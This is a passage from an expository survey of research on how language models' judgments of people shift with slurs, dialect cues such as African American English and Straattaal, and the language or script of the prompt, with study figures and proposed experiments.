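In a suitable test, researchers would give the model a tenant's payment record and a landlord's note that uses either the slur or the neutral term. They would ask in separate calls whether the note is acceptable, how prejudiced the landlord is, and how likely the tenant is to pay next month's rent. The choice of word should change the first two answers but not the third, since the record shows how the tenant pays. "Boche" is too dated for a real experiment, so researchers would need a slur in current use.

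A third version of the note could say "the goddamn German". Jeshion regards this phrase as essentially equivalent in meaning to a slur, but it contains no word that is taboo because of the group it names. If it lowered the tenant's rating as much as the slur did, the model would probably be reacting to contempt in general. If only the slur lowered the rating, the model would more likely be reacting to something it had learned about that particular word. Neither result would settle which theory of slurs is right, because both concern only what the model has learned.

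Researchers would have to count refusals separately, because a model may decline to answer when a prompt contains a slur, and leaving those cases out could hide an effect or create a false one. A slur could also raise a model's rating of a person. If post-training has taught the model to respond sympathetically to targets of abuse, it may rate a tenant described with a slur higher than his payment record warrants.

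## Dialect as an unstated label

A tenant's dialect can work like a label, suggesting which group he belongs to even if nobody states it. If he writes "She be working late" to mean that his wife usually works late, many American readers will guess that he is Black. This use of "be" for habits belongs to African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar that linguists associate with the descendants of enslaved people in the United States.

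Dialect is an imperfect cue to race. Many Black Americans don't speak African American English, or speak it only among friends, and some people who aren't Black grew up with it. In experiments with recordings, listeners identify its speakers as Black more often than they would by chance, but not every time. Unlike a label, a dialect comes from the person being judged rather than from whoever describes him, so a reader has more reason to treat it as evidence about him. A difference between judgments of two dialects isn't strictly a label effect, although it raises many of the same problems.

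### The matched-guise method

Sociolinguists study attitudes to dialects with the matched-guise method, which dates from 1960. In its classic form, one bilingual speaker records the same passage in two languages or dialects. Listeners who believe they are hearing two people then rate each speaker's character. Since the voice and the content stay the same, any difference in the ratings must come from the language or dialect.

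Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted the method to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into prompts that did not mention race, such as "A person who says ... tends to be", and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word.

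For n pairs of texts, the association of an adjective x with the dialect is:

q(x) = (1/n) × Σ log( P(x after dialect text) / P(x after standard text) )

If the model gave "lazy" a probability of 1.2% after the dialect version and 1.0% after the standard one (invented numbers), that pair would contribute log 1.2, or about 0.18, to the score. A positive score means that the dialect makes the adjective more likely, not necessarily that the model would usually choose it.

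The researchers also ran the test on 2,000 unrelated tweets in each variety. These texts differ in topic as well as dialect, so the comparison is less controlled, but it is closer to how an employer might screen applicants' social media posts.

### Praise for the group, harsh judgments of its dialect

The adjectives came from a series of surveys in which Americans chose the traits they considered typical of various ethnic groups. Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The five adjectives that GPT-4 associated most with the dialect were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompts openly described people as Black or white, its top five for Black people were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

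Hofmann and colleagues call the first kind of stereotype covert and the second overt. They report that the models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any that researchers had recorded from people, including in the earliest survey, from 1933. That comparison is loose because the people in the surveys chose traits for African Americans as a group, while the models' ranking shows which adjectives the dialect made more likely relative to standard English. A ranking also doesn't show the size of the changes in probability, which can be small. The contrast between GPT-4's two lists is more reliable because the same kind of score produced both.

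The dialect also affected the models' decisions. Among 84 occupations, the models associated it most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was an unrelated tweet, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models sentenced 27.7% of dialect users and 22.8% of standard English users to death rather than life in prison.

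In a longer preprint of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues give figures for each model. GPT-4 convicted 49.8% of dialect speakers and 35.3% of other speakers, while the largest version of GPT-2 showed no difference. The overall gap in convictions was 2.7 percentage points with unrelated tweets and 8.5 with matched tweets, so differences in topic can't explain the larger gap.

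Larger models showed more covert prejudice and less overt prejudice. The researchers think this is because developers know about open racism and remove much of it by filtering data and training with human ratings, but have had no comparable measures against prejudice toward a dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. Respectful examples of the dialect may therefore be rare compared with online parodies of it.

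### Newer models

The contrast also appears in much more recent systems. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Researchers often use such models to annotate texts, for instance to mark which ones sound angry. Törnberg asked the models yes-or-no questions about short texts and measured how the share of "yes" answers changed with a cue to the writer's group.

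One experiment varied the first name in otherwise identical self-introductions and asked models 39 questions about them. The other varied dialect and asked 16 questions about 35 pairs of texts that Törnberg had written, one in each variety. The table gives the average change in percentage points for five questions that appeared in both experiments.

| Question | Black name instead of white name | African American English instead of standard English |
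|---|---|---|
| Hireable? | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Professional tone? | −0.9 | −77.4 |
| Educated speaker? | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Self-disciplined? | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Poor? | +0.5 | +7.8 |

All 19 models rated applicants with Black names as slightly more hireable than those with white names, though the difference was not significant in any single model. The advantage for Arab names averaged 7.6 points and was significant in 12 models. But all 19 models rated people who wrote in dialect as less hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected the bias that auditors most often look for.

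The two columns don't give a fair comparison of names and dialect. Some of the names on the Black list, such as Harriet and Bryant, would hardly suggest race to most readers, while Törnberg applied up to nine features of the dialect wherever the grammar allowed. Models in the dialect experiment also received ten texts at once, usually a mix of both varieties, and could compare them.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the 2,019 tweet pairs on 12 traits, from 1 to 5. The models gave the dialect versions lower scores for traits such as intelligence and politeness and higher scores for aggression. The gaps grew when a model rated both versions in the same prompt, although not consistently across other variants of Llama, one of the three models. A test that shows one text at a time may therefore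 underestimate the bias in a system that ranks job applicants.

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used real conversations, which don't come in matched pairs. They took 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, and placed each one before a new question, such as whether a symptom requires a doctor or whether the user qualifies for a government benefit. Each question was worded the same way for everyone. Two models, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, then answered.

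In some areas, more than half of the answers differed significantly between Black and white users or between women and men. Both models recommended lower starting salaries to most groups of non-white users for the same job and qualifications, but the largest average difference was a little over $400. They were more likely to advise most non-white users to see a doctor, and less likely to tell women that they qualified for benefits, although eligibility didn't depend on gender.

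These results show that an earlier conversation can change a practical answer, but not that dialect is responsible. The conversations differed in topic, and some users may have stated their identity outright. The vast majority of the Black participants came from Africa, so the findings provide little evidence about African American English. Kearney and colleagues also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, which makes its answers more likely to change.

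### When naming the dialect increases the bias

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found more bias when the group was named than when it was left unstated, unlike the 2024 results. The study tested ten models on seven regional varieties, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. More than 40% of Germans speak a regional dialect, so the dialects don't mark a racial minority. People tend to associate them with rural life and friendliness, and in some cases with a lack of education.

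Each prompt introduced two writers. In the "usage" condition, the prompt included a passage from a Wikipedia article in dialect and the same passage in standard German. In the "naming" condition, it included only descriptions such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect" and "Writes in standard German". The model then assigned adjectives to the writers. In a separate task, the model wrote a short profile of each writer and decided, for example, which should visit a careers stall for psychiatrists and which a stall for farmworkers.

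Scores ran from −1 to 1, where 1 means the answers always followed the stereotype. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.98 for linking dialect speakers with a lack of education when the prompt named them as dialect speakers, and 1.0 when it saw only their writing. In the decision task, 117 of 120 combinations of model, trait and condition showed a significant bias. The only favourable stereotype was that dialect speakers are friendly. The models followed it in the decision task, but in the adjective task they more often called dialect speakers unfriendly.

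Naming the dialect usually had a larger effect than using it. Among comparisons with a significant difference, naming led to more bias in 70% of cases for adjectives and 88% for decisions. The larger model in each family was usually more biased.

Scores close to 1 are less alarming than they sound, because even a slight tendency produces the maximum score if it decides every answer. The model has to divide opposite adjectives or jobs between two writers and, in the naming condition, has no information about them except how they write.

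Kondapally and colleagues found the same pattern in English. When the prompt named each tweet's dialect, the models rated African American English even more negatively.

### People and models compared on Straattaal

The most detailed comparison with human attitudes concerns Straattaal ("street language"), a variety of Dutch that developed among young people in cities where families from Suriname, Morocco, Turkey and the Dutch Antilles had settled. It mixes Dutch with words from several other languages, such as "doekoe" ("money") from the Surinamese language Sranan.

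In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) first measured the attitudes of 83 Dutch speakers with an implicit association test. Participants sorted words and first names as fast as they could by pressing one of two keys. Straattaal words shared a key with names that suggest a migration background, such as Mohamed and Samira, in some rounds, and with names such as Martijn and Laura in others. Responding faster in the first kind of round indicates that a person associates Straattaal with migrants. The average score was 0.99 on a scale from −2 to 2, which indicates a strong association.

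On 100-point sliders, participants also rated Straattaal 45 points closer to "with migration background" than standard Dutch was, and 44 points closer to "negative". It was less clear who counted as a Straattaal speaker, because 21 of the 83 participants gave inconsistent answers when asked before and after the experiment whether they used it.

Seven models then did a similar task without a time limit. Each prompt gave a model two names, only one of which suggested a migration background, and a list of words to divide between them. The words came from a set of 75 Straattaal words and their standard equivalents. A score of 1 meant that the model gave every Straattaal word to the name that suggested a migration background and every standard word to the other. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80, and Qwen3-30B scored 0.05.

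Some prompts explicitly named the two language varieties and the ethnic backgrounds behind the names. This raised the models' scores by 0.36 on average, and the larger models scored close to 1. Oldenhof and colleagues also gave the word-sorting task to 40 more people. The labels made no difference for them, and their average score was 0.84.

People had little room to become more consistent, since 100 of their 160 completed tests already had a perfect score. This makes it hard to conclude that labels affect models but not people. The participants had probably recognised the two categories of words and sorted by category. The labels may have given the models the categories that the participants had worked out for themselves.

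A high score doesn't by itself show contempt, either. Straattaal developed in migrant communities, and a model that has learned this will tend to match its words with Moroccan or Turkish names. On the sliders, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 associated Straattaal with migration about as strongly as people did, at 50 points each. But they rated it only 6 and 10 points more negatively than standard Dutch, compared with 44 points for people.

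Those figures are low partly because some prompts told the models to answer as Straattaal users, which made them prefer Straattaal. Based on the differences Oldenhof and colleagues report between instructions, the average across the seven models would be about 25 points without that role. Even so, the models seem to have learned Straattaal's association with migrants more fully than the disapproval of it.

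Oldenhof and colleagues also doubt that the word-sorting task reveals an "implicit" attitude in a model. In people, timed-test scores correlated only weakly with slider ratings, at 0.19, whereas models' word-sorting scores correlated with their slider ratings at 0.58 even without labels. Models may use the same learned associations in both tasks, in which case "hidden" bias describes how the experimenter asked the question rather than a separate attitude inside the model.

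### Why the open label had opposite effects

In all four studies that compare hidden and open cues, the open version has a different meaning.

| Study | Hidden cue | Open cue | Effect of the open cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | tweets in dialect | "Black" or "white", with no tweet | much more favourable |
| Bui and colleagues | passages in dialect | name of the dialect, with no passage | usually more stereotyped |
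| Kondapally and colleagues | tweets in dialect | the same tweets plus the name of the dialect | more negative |
| Oldenhof and colleagues | Straattaal words and first names | the same words and names plus the variety and ethnic background | more stereotyped |

The other three studies named a way of speaking, but Hofmann and colleagues never named the dialect. Their open prompts mentioned race but not how the person spoke, so they covered Black professors who write standard English as well as speakers of the dialect. A model could easily have learned to avoid insulting "Black people" without learning the same caution about "African American English" or "Alemannic". That would fit Hofmann and colleagues' view that developers correct the prejudices they know about.

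Language explains less of the difference in findings, because Kondapally and colleagues used the same English tweets as Hofmann and colleagues and still found that naming increased the bias. The newer generation of models does not fully explain it either, since the models Törnberg tested still judged Black names favorably in hiring and the dialect harshly. However, a first name is only indirect evidence of race, so Törnberg's test did not exactly repeat the 2024 one.

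The task probably matters too. Asking a model to complete "A Black person is" looks like asking for a stereotype, and post-training teaches models to decline such requests or to answer with praise for the group. Asking it to divide words or jobs between two people looks more like a puzzle that a label helps to solve. This may be why naming ethnic backgrounds increased the scores for Straattaal even in models with extensive post-training.

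These explanations are easy to test together. The same model could choose adjectives for "a Black person", "a speaker of African American English", the writer of a tweet in the dialect, and the writer of the same tweet with the dialect named. If the adjectives turned negative once the prompt named the dialect, the kind of label would explain most of the conflict. If the model chose equally positive adjectives for "a speaker of African American English" and "a Black person", the task would be the more likely cause.

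### Whether the group has anything to do with it

Changing the dialect of a text also changes its spelling, its formality and sometimes its clarity. The tweet about the bad dream contains the casual spellings "cus" and "feelin", which people of every background use online, and its translation replaces them with "because" and "feel". A model might judge the original tweet more harshly because the writing is casual, without inferring anything about the writer's race.

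GPT-4 praises Black people when asked about them openly, which makes this objection harder to dismiss. If the model had only inferred that the author was Black and applied the same opinion, the dialect should have made its judgment of the author more favourable. The harsh adjectives must come from a less favourable opinion that the open question didn't bring out, a stereotype about Black people who speak this way, or a reaction to the writing itself.

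Hofmann and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They randomly changed a quarter of the words in the standard tweets, then measured how much more strongly the models associated the altered text with the adjectives in the 1933 stereotype than with other adjectives. The altered text scored 0.048 and the dialect 0.097. General untidiness might therefore account for up to half of the effect. The true share could be smaller, because random changes sometimes create features of the dialect, for instance by deleting "is". It could also be larger, because typing errors imitate informal style poorly.

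Lack of clarity is a less likely cause, because the damaged text was much harder for the models to predict than the dialect but produced weaker stereotypes. An invented error, "he am going", had no significant effect.

Comparisons with other dialects are more informative, since those are also non-standard. In a set of translated stories, African American English scored 0.029, Appalachian English 0.015 and Indian English 0.006. The neatest test compared "finna", which is typical of African American English, with "fixin to", which is typical of the American South. Both are informal and mean "about to", but "finna" scored 0.070 and "fixin to" 0.033. Informality can't easily explain that difference, which suggests that the models respond partly to who uses the word. However, Hofmann and colleagues ran these controls only on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, which are long obsolete.

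Bui and colleagues made a similar check on newer models by damaging half the words in standard German. For every trait except friendliness, the models showed more bias against the dialects than against the damaged text. The Straattaal results partly support the objection, though. When Oldenhof and colleagues counted only the words a model could correctly paraphrase, the association with migrants fell by 0.08. Models may have assigned some words to Mohamed or Samira just because the words looked foreign.

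The objection applies most strongly to the largest differences in the annotation study. Whether "ain't" sounds professional is a question about style, and most people would say it doesn't, whoever wrote it. Törnberg's models were 69 points less likely to say that a text in the dialect came from an educated speaker, but only 6 points less likely to say that its author had attended university. Unless the models rarely said yes to the university question for either version of a text, they were mostly judging how the text sounded.

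Other answers are harder to justify. Llama 4 Maverick associated 22% of the dialect texts with prison and 26.9% with drug use, compared with 0% and 0.4% of the standard texts. Casual grammar is not evidence of either. Even these answers may reflect an association with poor people in general rather than Black people in particular.

A better control would compare the dialect with equally informal standard English, such as "she finna help" with "she's gonna help", and test current models. Both versions could also state that the applicant is Black, so that the model wouldn't have to infer race from the writing. Any remaining gap would then have to come from the style itself or from an association with Black people who write that way. Repeating the test with a white applicant would help separate these explanations, because lower ratings for the style alone should affect the Black and white applicants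 about equally.

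## The same group in different languages

Translating a text changes almost all of its words, whereas putting it into dialect leaves most of them unchanged. A model should still give a landlord in Berlin the same assessment of a Turkish applicant whether he asks in German or in English. Experiments on whether models do this have had mixed results. In some, a group moved from the bottom of a ranking to the top when the language changed. In others, the same preference appeared in every language and only its strength varied.

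### What a translation changes

A group's label differs between languages, and its connotation may differ too, particularly where the national language uses a name the group does not use for itself. Some labels also have no exact equivalent in another language. English "they" can refer to any group of people, but written Mandarin has one form for groups of women and another for all other groups of people, although the two sound the same.

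The label also appears in different training texts in each language. German texts about Turks come mostly from countries where Turks are a minority, while Turkish texts come mostly from a country where they are the majority. A model trained on both has learned outsiders' descriptions of Turks from the German texts and Turks' descriptions of themselves from the Turkish ones.

The formula for partly overlapping labels treated a model's rating as an average over the subgroups a label covers, plus a term for connotation. Ideally, a swap within one language changes only the connotation. A translation can also change which subgroups the label suggests and how the model rates each of them. In addition, the model may use the answer scale differently. For language l, a simple description is:

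answer(l) = α(l) + β(l) × judgment(l)

Here α(l) is a tendency to give high or low answers whatever the question, and β(l) is how widely the model spreads its answers.

Suppose a model rates a German tenant at 70 and a Turkish tenant at 66 in English, and the same two people at 63 and 55 in German (the numbers are invented). The Turkish tenant's rating is 11 points lower in German, but the German tenant's is also 7 points lower, so lower ratings for everyone could explain most of the drop. Comparing the two tenants within each language removes α(l) and leaves gaps of 4 points in English and 8 in German. The wider gap doesn't prove that the model judges Turks more harshly in German, because the model may spread all its German ratings twice as widely. The direction of a gap is therefore safer evidence than its size, as long as a higher rating means a better judgment in both languages.

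### Translations that change more than the language

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, had 11 models read transcripts of emergency calls in English and Mandarin and assign each call one of five priorities. Some pairs of transcripts differed only in whether the caller described the suspect as Black, and others only in whether a person was a man or a woman. Gender affected the priority much more in Mandarin, and race affected it more in English. However, the interpreter who wrote the Mandarin versions also replaced the places, street names and institutions with culturally appropriate ones, so the versions differ in setting as well as language, and either might have affected the models' judgments.

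Researchers can avoid translation by collecting texts that people wrote in each language. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) translated only the search terms and gathered 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German. The posts keep their local wording but describe different situations, so a difference between languages can't be attributed to language alone.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Surface Cues* that the original language of a model-written text became much harder to identify after they translated it, and harder still after they also masked the names. Some of what looks like cultural understanding in these texts may therefore be names and phrasing.

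Other studies compare answers across languages without comparing groups. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (Xu and Hu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B were less sensitive to stigmatising statements about mental illness when the prompt was in Chinese, and more often underestimated how severe a person's depression was. But a general reluctance to choose severe labels in Chinese would produce both results, even if the models viewed people with depression the same way in both languages.

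### Stereotypes in stories from ten languages

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of whether a group's local position matters. It collected about 650,000 short stories from 23 models. Each prompt gave the main character one attribute, such as "Muslim" or "low income", and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. Native speakers translated the prompts into ten languages. Three language models extracted the character's other attributes from each story, and the researchers looked for attributes that appeared with a label more often than expected by chance. A panel of 247 people in Britain rated these associations, and those with a median rating of at least 4 out of 5 counted as harmful.

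About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in at most two of the ten languages. Others, such as the link between women and administrative jobs, appeared in all ten.

Before running the tests, the researchers listed an "unmarked" region and religion for each language, which its speakers treat as the default, and a set of protected minorities. They predicted that models would produce fewer harmful associations about the unmarked groups in that language than in other languages, and more about the protected minorities. For each model, they compared the number of harmful associations about a group in that language with the average across languages where the group has a different status.

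| Prediction | Confirmed | Reversed | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer harmful associations about the unmarked group | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| More harmful associations about minorities | 7 | 4 | 15 |

The confirmed cases are plausible. Models produced fewer harmful associations about South Asians and Hindus in Hindi, about Latin Americans in Portuguese, and about atheists and agnostics in Chinese. They produced more harmful associations about Latin Americans and South Asians in English, about Jews and sub-Saharan Africans in French, and about people from the Middle East in Dutch.

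Ten of the eleven reversals concern Christians. Models produced more harmful associations about Christians in all seven languages where Christianity is the default religion, and fewer in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. These ten reversals are not independent, because each group of languages served as the comparison for the other.

Le Jeune and colleagues argue that the label "Christian" suggests different people in different languages. The harmful associations had little to do with religion and mostly concerned poor education and origin. In English stories, 78% of Christian characters had a low income, 47.5% were immigrants and 46% came from Latin America. In Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, Christian characters were mostly native-born and did not have the same signs of poverty. The word refers to the same group in every language, but the typical Christian in the stories differed, so if this explanation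 is right, the models' view of Christianity need not have changed.

The explanation fits the data, but the English figures are less striking than they look. Latin Americans made up 37% of all the English characters with a stated region, a larger share than North Americans, so the number of Latin American Christians partly reflects how often these models make any character Latin American. A language also corresponds only loosely to a society. In Spanish, two-thirds of the characters with a stated region were Latin American, and only 9% were European.

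The results for Muslims are hard to interpret. Le Jeune and colleagues listed Muslims as a minority in eight languages, and models did not produce significantly more harmful associations in any of them. But they compared each of these languages only with the two that did not list Muslims, Portuguese and Arabic. The one significant result, a reduction in Spanish, came from an unusually high number in Portuguese. The researchers acknowledge that it would have disappeared if they had added Muslims to the Portuguese list. They kept the list unchanged because revising it after seeing the results would have defeated the purpose of fixing it in advance.

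The 15 inconclusive tests of minorities don't rule out an effect of language. Each model wrote only 36 stories per label in each language, a small sample for detecting a modest change. The British panel may also have missed stereotypes that people in India or Ukraine would recognise as harmful.

### Names in another script

*Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI* (Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo, 2026) used a task closer to a rating. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 received only a person's name and predicted either the person's score in a mathematics competition or how authentic the person was. The study used 5,000 names for each of nine ethnic groups, with prompts in English, Chinese and Thai. The names appeared in the Latin alphabet in all three languages. The Chinese prompts were also run with names in Chinese script, and the Thai prompts with names in Thai script. Two models, two questions and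 five combinations of language and script gave 900,000 responses.

The researchers ranked the nine groups in each condition and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the opposite order. DeepSeek's mathematics ranking barely changed between conditions, with a correlation of 0.90 or more for every pair. Chinese names always came first, Russian names second, and White, Hispanic and Black names at the bottom.

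GPT's mathematics ranking depended more on the script of the names than on the language of the prompt. The three rankings with names in Latin letters had an average correlation of 0.94, and the two with names in Chinese or Thai script correlated at 0.97. The average correlation between these two sets was 0.66. White names rose from third place to first when written in Chinese or Thai script. In Thai prompts, Chinese names ranked first in Latin letters and sixth in Thai script.

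The Thai comparison is the cleanest in the study because the question stays in one language and only the script of the names changes. This makes it almost a swap test, but a Chinese name in Thai letters may be harder to recognise as Chinese, or may look like the name of a Thai citizen with Chinese ancestors. The script could then change which group the name suggests as well as how the model rates that group.

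Rankings for authenticity changed more. With GPT, Thai names came last when the prompt was in English and first when it was in Thai script. With DeepSeek, they also came first in Thai script, about 6 points above the average for all groups, but fifth when the Thai prompt used Latin letters. Iranian and Russian names, though, stayed near the bottom in both models.

Translation may partly explain the larger changes. A mathematics score means much the same in any language, but a Thai word for "authentic" might suggest a genuine Thai name as easily as a sincere character. Ranks also don't show how far apart the groups' scores are, so a small change in scores can move a group several places. Both models are now old, and newer versions may behave differently.

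### Shifts that affect every group

A model can treat everyone differently in another language without favouring any group. The clearest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026). The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations where users gave Claude a subjective task, about 5,000 for each combination of three models and 20 languages. Claude labelled which of 339 values each response expressed. The researchers reduced these labels to four axes, which account for 15% of the variation, and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

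Claude's responses varied most by language on the axis from warmth to rigour. They leaned furthest toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where Claude more often joked and praised the user's ideas, and furthest toward rigour in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality.

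These results describe Claude's manner with users, not its opinion of any group. They illustrate α(l), the general tendency in the formula above. If the same warmth affected ratings, every tenant would score higher in Hindi than in Russian, and an experimenter who tested only one group might mistake this for sympathy with that group. Because the adjustments can't make the conversations identical, some of the difference may still come from what people ask in each language.

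Another general pattern is favouritism toward one's own group. Earlier research in English had found that models write more positively after "We are" than after "They are". *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of ten Chinese models in Mandarin. The models completed sentences that began with "we" or "they", some of which also named one of 240 social groups.

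Nearly all the models wrote more positive sentences after "we" and more negative ones after "they". Many of the odds ratios were between 1.0 and 1.2, and a ratio of 1.2 would raise a probability of 50% to only about 55%. Sentences from models without post-training were more hostile toward "they". On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, sentences about "they" typically scored 0.01 to 0.04 higher than those about "we", but for sexual orientation the "we" sentences scored higher.

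The written Mandarin "they" for groups of women led to higher toxicity scores than the default "they" in several models, mainly those without post-training. An English test would miss this because English has only one "they". The two Mandarin forms don't refer to the same groups, so the difference may come from how the models write about women rather than from the pronoun itself.

Liu and colleagues used only Chinese prompts. They found a bias in the same direction as one known from English, but their results don't show whether it is equally strong in both languages, because the models and groups were different.

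### One direction in twelve languages

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasLab*, compared languages directly and found no reversals. Ten models responded to statements about six workplace topics in 12 languages, on a scale from −2 for "strongly disagree" to +2 for "strongly agree". Each statement had a mirror image, such as "Male managers tend to be more effective than female managers" and the same sentence with "male" and "female" exchanged. The preference for A over B is:

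preference = ( agreement with "A is better" − agreement with "B is better" ) / 2

If a model tends to agree with everything in Hindi, that tendency raises both terms equally and cancels out. The researchers also varied the instructions around each statement and repeated each version 30 times, which produced 43,200 responses.

On every topic, the average preference was in the same direction in all 12 languages. Models favoured female managers, older workers, remote work, the four-day week and AI-assisted hiring, and they regarded candidates with employment gaps as equally capable. The largest difference between two languages, 0.84 points, occurred for employment gaps and AI hiring. Preferences were strongest on these topics, so one would expect the largest differences there if models spread their answers more widely in some languages than in others.

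For the two demographic topics, the "favoured" group may simply be the one whose superiority the model rejects less strongly. GPT-5.2 strongly disagreed every time that male managers are more effective. It also disagreed that female managers are more effective, with an average of −0.98 under the study's scoring rule. Its 0.51-point preference for women is half the difference between these two levels of disagreement. The pattern that held across languages may reflect a readiness to object to claims that men are superior, rather than a belief that women manage better. The researchers describe the response to the statement about women as partial endorsement, which doesn't fit their own scoring.

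The published check on the direction of preference also averages all ten models, so one model could reverse its preference in one language without changing the sign of the average. This is most likely for age, where several models' preferences were close to zero.

### How the same judgment can produce a different "yes"

If "yes" expressed approval in one language and disapproval in another, β(l) in the formula for answers would be negative. A model's preference would then seem to reverse between the languages even though its judgment was the same. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) describes an experiment designed to detect this.

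Researchers gave eight models up to 105 short stories in which someone does something acceptable, debatable or wrong. They wrote the questions separately in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French instead of translating them. Each story came with plain questions ("Was what Finn did wrong?"), negative ones ("Wasn't what Finn did wrong?") and two other forms. The models had to reply with a freely worded sentence, a sentence beginning with a verdict, a sentence beginning with yes or no, or a letter standing for a complete statement such as "I oppose what Elsa did".

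They also asked each question with the opposite term, for instance "right" instead of "wrong". Let p be the share of replies that call the act wrong when the question says "wrong", and q the share that call it wrong when the question says "right". The judgment and the answering habit are then:

judgment = (p + q) / 2

habit = (p − q) / 2

If p is 60% and q is 80% (invented numbers), the model judges the act wrong 70% of the time and has a habit of −10 points. The minus sign means the model favors "no", because answering "no" lowers p and raises q.

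Two methods were then used to classify the same replies. A fixed rule used only the opening "yes" or "no", while another language model judged what the whole sentence asserted. Native speakers checked 400 of the model's judgments in four languages and agreed with 95.5% of them. Because the replies were the same, any disagreement between the two methods must come from how each interpreted them.

The two readings disagreed in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative questions. In English, the opening word followed the rule in 97% of replies to questions like "Wasn't that wrong?", so "yes" meant it was wrong. In Chinese, the opening word followed the rule in only 21% of replies to the equivalent questions, and "yes" usually meant it was not wrong. An experimenter who counted each "yes" as the same answer would report a reversal between the two languages, even though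 the full sentences gave nearly the same judgments as replies to the plain questions.

Even on plain questions, every model preferred "no" in every language, by 11 points on average. The size of the preference varied with the combination of model and language. Researchers who ask only whether a group is trustworthy, and never whether it is untrustworthy, could mistake this variation for a change in opinion.

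Huang, Lu and Cai compared each model's judgments across languages. When models answered with letters, the same model's judgments in two languages had an average correlation of 0.88 across the stories, compared with 0.81 for two different models in the same language. The researchers then removed the pattern that all models shared in each language. In 39 of 48 cases, the closest match to a model's remaining pattern was the same model in another language; about 5 would be expected by chance. When models answered in free sentences, this happened in only 15 cases, perhaps because most scores were then at one end of the scale or the other.

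A model's moral judgments therefore carry over between languages to a considerable extent, although similar answers don't show that it reaches them using the same internal features. The answers still differed by an average of 0.10 per story on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be a substantial label effect. The stories also concern individual acts, so a model could judge Finn the same way in every language and still rate Thais differently in Thai than in other languages.

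### When the direction changes

These studies conflict partly because they covered different topics. *BiasLab* included only two demographic comparisons, between men and women and between older and younger workers. Every society includes all of these groups, and none of them becomes a small minority when the language changes. The clearest reversals in the other studies involved Christians and people with Thai names, who can be a majority where one language is spoken and a small minority where another is. *StereoTales* found a link between women and administrative jobs in all ten of its languages, which fits this explanation.

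The topic can't explain all of the variation, because DeepSeek kept its mathematics ranking for the same nine ethnic groups that GPT reordered. GPT also changed its order when only the script was different. Some of the variation must come from how each model was trained.

The amount of other information in the prompt probably matters too, because a change of language is less likely to reverse a judgment that the facts already determine. A model given only a name must rely on its associations with that name, which can differ between languages. In the police study, demographic bias appeared mainly when the seriousness of the incident was unclear, and it largely disappeared when the call itself determined the priority.

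The number of comparisons also affects how often researchers find a reversal. A ranking of nine groups contains 36 pairs, and any of them can change order. *BiasLab* checked only one average per topic and language, which left far fewer chances to find a reversal. According to *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), earlier multilingual studies found that stereotyping varied between languages but followed no single pattern, as one would expect if the group, the model and the method all affect the result.

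One experiment could separate these explanations. It would test models in Arabic, French and Hindi on mirrored statements, such as "Christian tenants are more reliable than Muslim tenants" and the reverse, along with statements about men and women. Half of the prompts would describe particular tenants and their payment records, and each model's results would be reported separately. If only the religious preference reversed between languages, the groups' local position would be the likely cause. If it reversed only in prompts without payment records, a lack of information would be part of the explanation.

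The same experiment could include two labels for one group in each language, such as "sans-papiers" (people without papers) and "clandestins" in French. None of the studies above did this, so they don't show whether a label effect found in English would go in the same direction in other languages.

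## Whether a model has one representation of a group or many

If a model rates Maria lower when she is called an "illegal alien" than when she is called an "undocumented immigrant", any of three mechanisms could produce that gap. The model might have a single category for immigrants without papers that both labels activate, with each label adding its own approval or blame. It might instead have a separate set of associations for each phrase and no shared category. Or it might use the phrase as a clue to who is writing and adjust its answer to suit that person.

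### Three hypotheses and their predictions

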